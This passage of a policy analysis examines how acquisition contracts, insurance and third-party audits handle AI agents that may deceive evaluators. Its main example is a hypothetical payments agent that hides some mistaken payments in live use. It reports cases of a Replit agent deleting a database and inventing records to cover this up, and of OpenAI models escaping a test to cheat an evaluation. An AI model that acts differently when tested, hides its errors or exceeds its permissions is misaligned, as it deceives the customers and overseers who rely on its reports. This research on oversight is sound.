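Suppose the consultants examining Tallow Street also find that the agent reports all of its mistaken payments in the company's test environment, where every bank account is a dummy. In thirty days of live records, it reported only thirty-four of forty. This may be because the agent recognises the test environment, or because real invoices are messier. The fund still wants to buy the company for the $75 million it offered after the earlier findings, and its lawyers have several ways to deal with the six missing reports.

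They could ask for a lower price. If the fund expects to spend $2 million on repairs and customers' claims, it might offer $73 million. It would keep the $2 million even if no customer ever complained, but would bear any cost above that.

They could also ask for a representation that the agent reports mistakes as reliably in use as in tests. Both sides know this is untrue, so Tallow Street would list the six payments in a disclosure schedule, an attachment of exceptions to the seller's representations. A seller is generally not liable for exceptions it has disclosed, which means the representation would protect the fund only against cases Tallow Street had not mentioned.

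The lawyers would want an indemnity for the problem they already know about. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse a particular kind of loss, and the fund could claim under it without proving that anyone made a false statement. But Tallow Street's owners might have spent the money by the time it claimed, so the fund could ask for part of the price to go into escrow, where a neutral third party holds it. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) summarises a study by SRS Acquiom, a merger services company. The median escrow for such claims was 10 per cent of the deal's value among uninsured deals that closed in 2025. For Tallow Street that would be $7.5 million.

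Finally, the contract could require Tallow Street to fix the agent before the sale closes, and let the fund withdraw if a new check of live records still finds unreported mistakes.

The repair is the only term that changes the agent, since the others just determine who pays when it fails. If the fund abandons the deal, Tallow Street can keep using the same agent to pay its customers' invoices, and a confidentiality agreement would probably stop the fund from warning those customers. Still, a seller that expects buyers to negotiate this hard has a financial reason to find and fix faults before looking for a buyer, which is how Tomei and colleagues expect markets to improve safety.

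### Reed Smith's advice on AI deception

In a 2026 client alert, Reed Smith applies these contract terms to AI systems that deceive their evaluators. It calls the problem "AI sandbagging", and includes both companies that hide what their systems do and systems that hide it without instruction. (Deal lawyers already used "sandbagging" for something else: a buyer who knows that a representation is false, completes the purchase anyway and then claims compensation.)

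The alert recommends that the target make four statements about its AI:

- It has not designed, trained or instructed any system to mislead evaluators.
- Its models contain no mechanism, "intentionally embedded or emergent", that is likely to detect a test and change the model's behaviour in a way that undermines the assessment.
- It has attacked its own systems to look for hidden triggers, test detection and reward hacking, and has fixed or disclosed every significant finding. (Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success.)
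- It has followed written procedures for investigating deceptive or unexplained behaviour.

The disclosure schedule would list known anomalies, reward hacking, red-team findings and any research into deceptive behaviour. Reed Smith advises buyers to check the list against test logs and internal messages.

The buyer would also get the right to run adversarial tests before closing, under rules that protect the target's trade secrets. Both sides would agree beforehand how serious a result must be to matter, and whether it would lead to a repair deadline, a price cut, an indemnity or the end of the deal. The fund could then copy real invoices into Tallow Street's test environment. If the agent still failed to report some mistakes, messy invoices would be the more likely explanation. If it reported them all, the fund would have more reason to suspect that the agent recognises the test.

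The results would be less useful if the agent changed before closing. Florman and Dubyak's sample contract forbids the seller from making material changes to its AI systems before then without the buyer's consent. Tallow Street could promise this for its own software, but the developer of the language model it rents might still update the model.

### Promising what nobody knows

A seller knows whether it deliberately trained a system to mislead evaluators, but it cannot be nearly as sure that the system did not learn to do so anyway. Models in Souly and colleagues' study sometimes recognised that they were being tested. Reed Smith's representation would be false only if a model also changed its behaviour in a way that undermined the assessment. A seller would struggle to rule out that change by testing a model that can recognise tests. Tallow Street would find it even harder, because it did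 not train its language model and may know little about how the developer did.

A seller can still honestly sign such a statement without being certain of it, because a representation can work as a promise to pay if the statement proves false. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, advises buyers to use representations both to learn about known problems and to "allocate the risk of unknown issues between the parties". Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent has a hidden tendency to conceal mistakes, which would cost the fund $10 million. The promise would then cost Tallow Street's owners $500,000 on average. They might accept that in return for a higher price, although they would be carrying the risk for a system that the fund will control after the sale.

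Many sellers prefer to add the words "to the seller's knowledge" to their statements. Florman and Dubyak's sample contract does this in its statement that the target's AI complies with the law. SpaceX's agreement to buy the maker of the coding tool Cursor, filed in its *Form 8-K* (2026), defines knowledge as what certain named people actually know after reasonable inquiry. That probably requires them to question their engineers and read existing reports, but not to run new experiments.

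With this qualifier, a promise about emergent deception loses most of its value, because the main danger is behaviour that nobody has noticed. A seller that had watched its agent hide mistakes and kept quiet would still be in breach. The buyer can also insist that the statement about past testing stay unqualified, since a company should know which tests it has run. It would also be easier to prove that a statement about testing was false. To show that a hidden mechanism existed at the time of the sale, the fund would have to rule out a later update to the language model as the cause, which would be hard because Tallow Street deletes its logs after thirty days.

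### What signed contracts contain

Reed Smith's alert is advice to clients, and it does not cite any deal that used these terms. The SpaceX agreement, signed in June 2026, is a useful comparison because it values Cursor's maker, Anysphere, at $60 billion and AI is central to the product. Anysphere states that it has complied with AI laws, binding industry standards, its contracts and its own written policies, and that it has reasonable policies on bias, transparency and management oversight. The section on AI does not mention red-teaming, reward hacking or models that behave differently when tested. If Anysphere's own policies required tests for deception, skipping them could make its statement of compliance false, but the agreement does not require it to have such a policy.

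The agreement gives SpaceX reasonable access to Anysphere's staff, records and existing data before closing, but no express right to test its models. It also forbids SpaceX from sampling soil or building materials without permission. The contract addresses polluted land, which buyers have worried about for decades, more explicitly than the behaviour of the AI.

SpaceX could not easily have left the deal over a hidden flaw. Most false representations would let it leave only if they had a "material adverse effect" on the business as a whole. A flaw that cost Anysphere $50 million would probably not meet that standard at a company valued at $60 billion. However, SpaceX may have tested the product before signing. The two companies had been working together since April, and the public filing omits some of the contract's schedules.

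Law Insider's *Common use of Generative AI Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from a merger agreement involving JFB Construction Holdings. In the clause, the target states that it follows industry best practices, including regular testing "for accuracy and reliability". An AI agent could pass those tests and still hide its mistakes from customers.

Two contracts cannot show what most buyers negotiate, and the parties to private deals rarely publish theirs. In *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), lawyers at Quarles & Brady report seeing buyers negotiate stronger terms. These "technical walk rights" let a buyer abandon a purchase if an audit cannot establish where a model came from or finds basic licensing problems. The lawyers link the general concern about training data to a copyright settlement in which Anthropic agreed to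 pay about $1.5 billion and destroy the infringing datasets. Buyers can evidently get a technical audit and a right to withdraw when they fear losing the asset they are paying for. If a case about a deceptive model proved as expensive, they might also demand audits of a model's behaviour and a right to withdraw based on the results.

Sellers may resist making representations about AI safety. In the SRS Acquiom study, the share of deals in which the seller made no representation about cybersecurity rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 22 per cent in 2025. Fasken suggests the rapid development of AI as one possible explanation. If sellers are becoming reluctant to make representations about cybersecurity, they are unlikely to volunteer any about emergent deception.

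### Insurance against false representations

Buyers often insure themselves instead of relying on the seller. About 46 per cent of the deals that SRS Acquiom studied used representations and warranties insurance, which pays the buyer when the seller's contractual statements prove false. This insurance lets sellers receive nearly all of their money at closing. The median escrow for claims in insured deals was 0.5 per cent of the deal's value in 2025, or $375,000 for a company like Tallow Street. In 57 per cent of insured deals, the seller's representations did not survive closing, so a buyer who later found a false one would usually have to claim from the insurer.

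Financier Worldwide's *Managing transactional risk* (2026), a discussion among underwriters, a broker and advisers, explains how insurers decide what to cover. The underwriter expects written reports from the buyer's advisers, asks its own questions and usually finishes its review within a week. David Seno, the broker, says underwriters match the cover for each representation to the buyer's due diligence on it. The policy typically pays up to about 10 per cent of the purchase price.

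For Tallow Street, the insurer might offer up to $7.5 million of cover but exclude the six unreported payments, because the fund already knows about them. If the fund had not checked how the agent reports mistakes, the insurer could exclude that whole subject.

Insurers' AI exclusions were still taking shape in 2026. Foley Hoag's *M&AI* reports that underwriters have begun their own due diligence on targets' AI and that exclusions are "beginning to surface". Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* distinguishes an exclusion for a known problem, such as one dataset or one customer's claim, from a wider one that an insurer may seek when the buyer's records are incomplete. The wider exclusion could remove cover for losses from the performance of any of the target's AI systems. Fasken's lawyers think some insurers may go further and adopt standard "absolute" exclusions for anything connected to AI,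 which could apply even to ordinary software, depending on how the policy defines AI. Neither firm estimates how many policies contain these clauses.

The roundtable members disagree on whether buyers examine AI well enough. Seno counts AI among the subjects where buyers fall short. Timothy Grosso, an underwriter, generally hasn't seen a problem and says that buyers hire suitable experts. Marc Sherman, who advises insurers on claims, says there may be no established way to examine AI. If so, even competent experts may have no agreed test to run.

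### Whether the rule on known problems discourages looking

The exclusion for known problems seems to discourage buyers from looking for faults, since a buyer that finds one loses its cover for it. The exclusion for unexamined subjects encourages them to look, since they have no cover for subjects they didn't check. Which effect is stronger depends on how thorough a check the insurer demands.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Tallow Street's agent has a hidden fault that would cost the fund $5 million. A week of reading and interviews costs $20,000 and would miss the fault. A thorough test costs $200,000 and would find it, and the fund would then get a matching price cut or walk away. Under the policy, the fund bears the first $400,000 of any loss. Its expected costs, leaving out the premium, would be:

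| What the fund does | Insurer requires no check | Insurer accepts a superficial check | Insurer requires a thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| A week of reading and interviews | $60,000 | $60,000 | $520,000 |
| A thorough test | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Thorough testing saves the fund money only if the insurer insists on it. If the insurer accepts a superficial check, that becomes the fund's best choice, which is the dilution that sceptics of paid assessment fear. This seems the most likely outcome for alignment at present, because an underwriter with a week and no established framework has little basis for rejecting a weak report. An absolute AI exclusion would give the fund a better incentive. The fund would bear the whole $5 million loss itself, as in the last column, so the thorough test would again be its cheapest option.

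Real buyers have other reasons to be careful. Grosso points out that they bear any loss above the policy's limit. Garry Gordon, another underwriter, says that insurers consider a buyer's record and are wary of buyers known for superficial due diligence. But he also complains that some buyers now use insurance as a substitute for careful work. Insurers have an interest in blaming their clients for rising claims, and none of the speakers gives figures on how much testing buyers do.

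Another disadvantage of thorough testing is that it nearly always finds problems, which insurers may then refuse to cover. An insurer that learned how hidden instructions had fooled Tallow Street's agent might exclude all losses from manipulated invoices, while a buyer that had run a weaker test might get fuller cover. Insurers and buyers can also argue after a loss about whether the buyer already knew of the problem. Fasken advises buyers to negotiate narrow exclusions tied to specific facts. For the fund, that might mean excluding the weakness behind the three diverted payments, but not every way of deceiving the agent.

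The seller's incentives may weaken more than the buyer's. Hilary Weiss, also an underwriter, questions whether sellers who keep little or no liability still have enough reason to disclose carefully. If Tallow Street's engineers report a strange result, the insurer may exclude it from coverage, and the fund may then ask the owners for the indemnity they hoped to avoid. A company that never tested its agent avoids this problem because it has no strange results to report. Reed Smith's proposed statement about past testing would make it harder for sellers to stay ignorant in this way, but only if buyers insist on it.

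Seno describes an arrangement that could at least ease the time pressure. An insurer can issue a policy with a conditional exclusion, which it removes once the buyer has completed a satisfactory investigation. The fund could sign within its four weeks and then spend two months testing the agent for deception. If the testing went badly, the exclusion would stay, so the fund would also need an indemnity or a right to walk away.

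## What insurers check and what they refuse to cover

Liability insurance, unlike representations and warranties insurance, pays when a company's product harms customers or other people. An insurer that sells it for an AI system therefore has to judge the system itself for as long as the policy lasts. A few insurers now test AI systems before covering them. Many more are rewriting their ordinary business policies to exclude AI losses entirely.

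### How AIUC certifies and insures an agent

AIUC, the startup where Trout works, bases its insurance on a standard called AIUC-1, which it revises every quarter. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six areas. Its text accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
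|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attack the agent, for instance with hidden instructions |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful output, including deception |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs, and name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

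Suppose Tallow Street wants a certificate. It first agrees with the assessors which product they will examine, then collects its policies, settings and records. An accredited auditor checks these materials against the standard. BSI is one such auditor, and investors may also see its confirmation letters for AI models. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs.

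AIUC runs the technical tests itself. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks, modelled on real failures. AIUC's submission gives an example close to Tallow Street's business, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. The auditor would confirm that the agent can use only approved tools, that its payments have a limit and that the company records every payment. The testers would then try to make the agent break those limits. Human approval for sensitive payments is optional. After Tallow Street has fixed the problems the tests found, AIUC reviews the evidence and issues the certificate.

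The test results behind the certificate can help an insurer set its terms, though the certificate itself does not insure anyone. The results include pass and fail rates for each kind of risk, according to ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voices. AIUC arranges the policy but relies on established insurers to carry the risk, according to TBPN Digest (2026). It could hardly carry the risk itself, since it had raised $15 million and offers up to $50 million of cover to a single client. If AIUC's tests miss a fault, most of the cost falls on insurers that did not run them. AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, tests the agents and helps to sell the policies.

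ElevenLabs (2026) announced in February that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1, covering the actions of its voice agents. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, and the automation company UiPath have announced certificates, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* includes an AIUC-1 entry for Alpharun, which sells AI sales coaching. All four sell software to businesses that want reassurance, so they had a commercial reason to volunteer. Their participation is little evidence of whether a careless company would submit to the same tests.

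### Whether AIUC-1 tests alignment

AIUC's staff do regard misalignment as an insurance problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the forecast that GovAI hosts, with Trout as lead author, lists alignment failures among four common ways that agents go wrong. Its example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database after being told to make no changes, and invented about 4,000 records to cover this up.

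A test of unauthorised tool use might have caught the deletion, but the cover-up is harder to catch. AIUC-1 counts deception as a harmful output and requires outside tests for it, so a tester might catch an agent that gives customers false information. But under its 51 requirements, testers don't have to check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, or give it a reason to conceal a mistake. An agent like Tallow Street's, which leaves some mistaken payments unreported, could pass.

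Tallow Street could close part of this gap itself. AIUC-1 requires outside testers to look for any further risks the company lists, so if Tallow Street listed "conceals a mistaken payment", the testers would have to look for that. But a company can only list dangers it has thought of, and one that suspects its agent of dishonesty may prefer not to write it down.

Logs are another partial defence. AIUC advises regulators to rely on records of what an agent did, such as each payment and its result, because the reasoning a model displays may not be how it reached its decision. For Tallow Street, an investigator could compare the bank's records with the agent's reports and count the missing reports. This works only if the agent cannot alter the evidence. AIUC-1 calls for companies to control access to their logs, but storing them in a form that reveals tampering is optional.

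The language model that Tallow Street rents gets less scrutiny than the agent built on it. AIUC-1 requires Tallow Street to check how the model's developer handles data, security and legal compliance. Tallow Street must also obtain the developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not on alignment. AIUC accepts that checks on a deployed product and checks on the model's provider cannot replace each other. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier models for much the same reason.

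### What happens when the model changes

Outside testers must repeat their main tests at least every three months, including those for hidden instructions, harmful output, invented facts and misuse of tools. The auditor reviews policies and controls once a year. The quarterly tests are far more frequent than a yearly questionnaire, but the schedule is set by date rather than by changes to the software.

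If Tallow Street replaces its language model, the standard requires it to run its own tests and get approval from the person responsible. It does not expressly require outsiders to test the new version before it starts paying invoices. A model installed the day after a quarterly test could therefore run for almost three months with only the company's own checks. If the model is rented, its developer may also update it without any decision by Tallow Street. AIUC-1 suggests a 10 per cent change in test performance as one sign that a change needs approval, but an agent could become less honest without becoming less accurate.

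AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter than this. It recommends a targeted reassessment after changes such as a new model version, a new provider or new safety settings. But it does not go as far as the lapsing certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### Other insurers that test first

Munich Re, which relies heavily on a model's past performance, sells a different kind of policy. According to CSIS, the insurer and client agree on a target for accuracy or error, and the policy pays if the model misses it, without anyone having to prove why. If Tallow Street could insure a promise that its agent reports 99 per cent of mistaken payments, the policy would pay for a shortfall whether a messy invoice or a dishonest agent caused it. But the parties would need a reliable count of unreported mistakes, which a deceptive agent would try to prevent.

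Armilla AI sells broader cover for underperformance, invented facts and regulatory violations. It bases its underwriting on its own model evaluations and audits, according to a profile from Lloyd's, the London insurance market. As at AIUC, other companies supply the money, including the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per client in January and explicitly covers autonomous agents (Armilla AI, 2026).

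Some insurers ask about a system without testing it. Beazley's underwriters require clients to answer structured questions about AI governance to get cover. The GovAI report recommends asking whether managers know the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three dangerous powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. Tallow Street's agent has all three, because it reads strangers' invoices, sees bank details and sends money. An underwriter could learn this in one conversation, without running any of the 5,000 attacks. The underwriter would then know how much damage a hijacked or dishonest agent could do, but not whether the agent is honest.

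### What a safer system is worth in premium

The GovAI report sets out a method for pricing insurance on AI agents. The insurer estimates how much a failure would cost, how often failures happen and how heavily the client uses the system, then multiplies the three. It adjusts the result for the system's safeguards, the client's industry and the risk that many clients have failures at the same time, and adds a profit margin. Attacking the system helps the insurer estimate how bad a failure could be, and testing it under normal conditions helps estimate how often one will occur. These tests partly stand in for claims records, which would be out of date by the time an insurer had collected enough.

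Suppose Tallow Street buys a $10 million policy, and the insurer estimates a 2 per cent chance each year of a loss that uses up the whole amount. The insurer's expected loss is $200,000 a year. After an audit and the resulting repairs, the insurer lowers its estimate to 1 per cent, so its expected loss falls to $100,000. Leaving aside profit and expenses, it can cut the premium by no more than the $100,000 it expects to save. If a lower premium were Tallow Street's only reason for the audit and repairs, it would not spend more than that on them each year.

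The real discount would probably be smaller. If the insurer thought there was only an even chance that the audit was right, it would put the risk at 1.5 per cent and offer a discount of at most $50,000. Discounts in other markets are also modest. The GovAI report gives a maximum of about 25 per cent for good cybersecurity and 40 per cent for nuclear plants with good inspection results. On a $200,000 premium, those would be $50,000 and $80,000.

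None of these discounts would cover the cost of the $200,000, two-month test for deception that a consultancy might offer. On a $50 million policy, the largest AIUC offers, the same fall in risk would be worth $500,000 a year. That would pay for the test, but only if the insurer believed the result and thought deception was likely to cause a claim.

The premium also does not reflect harm above the policy's limit. If a failure at Tallow Street would cost its customers $40 million, cutting the chance from 2 to 1 per cent would reduce their expected losses by $400,000 a year. The insurer's share of that saving would still be $100,000.

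For some companies, getting insured at all may matter more than the discount. According to Insurtech Insights, ElevenLabs says certification allowed "leading insurers" to offer the cover. If Tallow Street would lose a contract worth $1 million a year without insurance, it might pay for tests that cost far more than any saving on the premium. It would then aim to pass the tests the insurer required, and would have no reason to add one for alignment.

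### How insurers are excluding AI

Most companies have never bought an AI policy, but their ordinary insurance may cover AI by accident. Policies for general liability, professional mistakes or cyberattacks often don't mention AI, so a court might require the insurer to pay. The industry calls this "silent" cover. In the GovAI report, Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Insurers have mostly not priced or examined this exposure. Others in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC does sell such a product, but the objection does not show that the figure is wrong.

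Insurers are now removing this accidental cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. The exclusion defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can "create content or responses". The GovAI report points out that this definition treats a program that writes text and waits for a reply the same as an agent that plans and acts for days.

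Some insurers want to exclude more. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and CSIS explains that an accusation alone could be enough to trigger the exclusion. If a customer wrongly blamed Tallow Street's agent for a payment that a human clerk had sent, the insurer could still refuse the claim. Other insurers cover AI but cap what they pay for it at a small part of the policy's usual limit.

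According to CSIS, the technology news site The Information reported on 23 April 2026 that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Insurers may choose not to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. CSIS still expects exclusions to become common as policies come up for renewal, because more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for them in 2026.

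CSIS also reproduces an analysis, based on work by the broker Aon, of 14 kinds of AI loss across eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover is available for 13, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. This is consistent with the claim that silent cover is widespread, because the analysis counts kinds of loss, while the 90 per cent figure for silent cover is a share of the AI risk that insurers do carry. Insurers could exclude most kinds of loss and still be heavily exposed to the rest.

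### When an agent breaks in

In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped onto the internet and searched for the answers to the test.

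Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". No human had ordered an attack. If a cyber insurance policy covers misuse by a "user" and defines that word as an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for losses caused by an agent acting alone. Hugging Face also had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not rely on a promise about the models' behaviour.

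The case was unusually serious, but Insurance Business also cites a METR report from May 2026 that documented 44 misalignment incidents involving agents from all the major developers. Insurers therefore have some evidence of how agents misbehave, but much less of what that misbehavior costs, because the incidents of summer 2026 did not cause substantial harm, according to CSIS. Insurers can use this record to design tests, but not yet to set reliable prices.

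### Whether exclusions lead companies to assessed cover

Exclusions could lead to more testing, because a company that discovers its ordinary policy no longer covers AI may buy a special policy and accept the tests that come with it. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create this kind of "repurchase demand". Armilla AI presented its higher coverage limits as a response to exclusions. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90 per cent saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it.

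However, a company willing to pay 10 per cent more may still not get the cover it needs. The GovAI report describes the new policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest users of AI will need. Some also exclude the companies most likely to want them. CSIS describes an addition to AXA XL's cyber policy that covers businesses developing their own generative models but not those using someone else's, so Tallow Street, which rents its language model, might not qualify.

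Even a policy written for AI agents may not cover losses caused by the underlying model. The GovAI report recommends excluding losses that start with the model's developer, because one fault could affect thousands of clients at once. If a model update made Tallow Street's agent dishonest, the insurer could argue that the fault lay with the developer. Tallow Street might reply that its own instructions had caused the problem. According to the report, it is often impossible to tell such causes apart without good technical records, so it may be unclear when a claim is made whether the exclusion applies.

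A company can still have reason to prevent a loss that its insurer excludes. If Tallow Street had no insurance and could afford a $10 million loss, a repair that cut the yearly chance of that loss from 2 to 1 per cent would save it an average of $100,000 a year, the same as the largest discount in the earlier example. It would also face the whole loss rather than only a premium. But if it could pay only $4 million before going bankrupt, the repair would save it an average of $40,000 a year, and its customers would bear the rest of any loss. An uninsured company also has to notice the danger itself, because no underwriter asks about it.

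Insurers did not examine much under silent cover either. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which CSIS quotes, insurers admitted that underwriters collected little data on clients' use of AI. An exclusion therefore rarely ends a careful assessment. At worst, an unexamined company loses its insurance, which makes its AI no less safe but may leave the people it harms without compensation.

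Which outcome is more common probably depends on customers. Large manufacturers could push Tallow Street into an assessed policy by insisting on proof of AI insurance, but customers who never read the exclusions will put no such pressure on it. American regulators could help settle the question by requiring insurers to report AI policies separately, as they already do for cyber insurance and as the GovAI report recommends. For now, many insurers are seeking exclusions and few companies are announcing assessed cover, which suggests that most companies losing AI cover are not replacing it.

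### Cover for the leading developers

Little is public about the insurance of the companies that build the most advanced models. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. CSIS compares this with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was five times as large. Anthropic agreed to pay the settlement from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon says the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for model developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Captives would set money aside for claims, but Trout objects that they do little to restrain their owners.

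Developers also limit what they owe their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS finds comparable terms at Anthropic and other developers. If Tallow Street pays $300,000 a year for its language model and a fault in the model costs it $2 million, it could recover at most $300,000 from the developer. Tallow Street would bear the other $1.7 million if its own insurer also excluded faults in the model. Developers protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but generally not against the consequences of an agent acting on its own.

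The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, because AI developers restrict access to some of them and the public tests have become too easy. Insurers therefore have to "price uncertainty rather than risk", in a phrase that CSIS quotes. To get cheaper cover, a developer could offer its insurer deeper access, but it would have to trust the insurer with valuable secrets. The GovAI report suggests that governments could also share summary scores from their classified tests with insurers.

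For the largest losses, the report points to American nuclear power, where ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. CSIS also favours a government guarantee for AI but doubts that the nuclear version would fit. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places, whereas one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses, and officials would have to decide which losses counted as a single disaster. The GovAI report adds that a government that offered a guarantee in advance could demand security and transparency from developers in return.

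## Who pays, who reads the report and whose losses count

An investor or insurer can hire a capable examiner and still get a poor result. The examiner may soften its findings to keep the client's business. It usually promises to show the report only to the client, so people outside the deal never learn what it found. The client bases its spending on its own possible losses, which may be a small part of the damage. A reform that fixes one of these problems can leave the others in place.

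### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state. Under a 1996 court scheme, highly polluting plants had to submit an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed degrees in relevant sciences, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

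The researchers tried a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited plants unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

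At the plants that still chose their own auditors, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For suspended particles, a major air pollutant, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit and placed 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59 per cent of plants over the limit.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement. Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution, which about six months after the last audits was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest sites. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the gap, which shrinks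 to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which they took as a sign that it helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

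In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney again and expose a false reading, an advantage that AI auditing may lack. A second team could repeat the tests on Tallow Street's agent, and would probably catch an auditor that had reported the agent was honest without running them. But if the agent recognised the tests, both teams would get the same wrong answer, and a bonus for accuracy would reward them for agreeing.

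The other advantage was that the regulator could act on the audits. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. An honest report could therefore lead to heavy losses for a plant, and Duflo and colleagues think this is why the plants cleaned up.

### Credit ratings under both payment models

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Some charge the company that issues a bond, and others charge investors. In 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging issuers, as Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before 1974 Moody's gave the higher ratings. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which closed the gap. They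 rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

A higher rating can still be more accurate. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), rating agencies that began charging issuers improved at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. The higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues observed may therefore have come from better information.

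Later comparisons also conflict on whether ratings are better when issuers or investors pay. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's, which issuers pay, was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and had similar or lower accuracy.

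Investors can also bias the agencies they pay. An investor that owns a company's bonds, for example, benefits from a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying client's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny can counteract it.

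Given these findings, having the buyer pay for due diligence is probably not enough to make it reliable. The findings also apply less directly to AI, because defaults eventually show which ratings were wrong, whereas an agent's dishonesty might never be discovered.

### When the buyer or the insurer pays

A fund that has not yet bought Tallow Street should want to hear bad news about it. But the partner who found the company may not want to, after spending months on the deal and telling colleagues that it will succeed. If the consultancy charges $100,000 per company and hopes for ten more jobs from the fund, a reputation for ruining deals could cost it $1 million in future fees.

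The prospect of repeat business can also make a consultancy more thorough, because a fund may stop hiring one that missed an expensive fault. This works best for faults that appear while the fund still owns the company, and hidden deception may not appear in that time.

Brundage and colleagues describe insurers as "natural principals" for auditors because an insurer that covers the agent has to pay claims. They also suggest that business customers in high-stakes industries, a regulator-run fund or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits. They say even a small levy could pay for a large expansion in auditing. Each arrangement gives the payer different reasons to want an accurate report or to accept a lenient one.

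| Who pays | Reason to want accuracy | Reason to accept leniency |
|---|---|---|
| The company under examination | It may want to find and fix faults | A good report attracts customers and investors |
| The buyer | It will own the faults | It may be eager to complete the deal |
| The insurer | It pays claims up to the policy limit | It wants to sell the policy |
| Business customers | A fault could harm them | They may want a certificate only for their files |
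| A regulator's fund or an industry levy | It does not depend on one company's approval | Its managers may face pressure from the industry and bear none of the losses |

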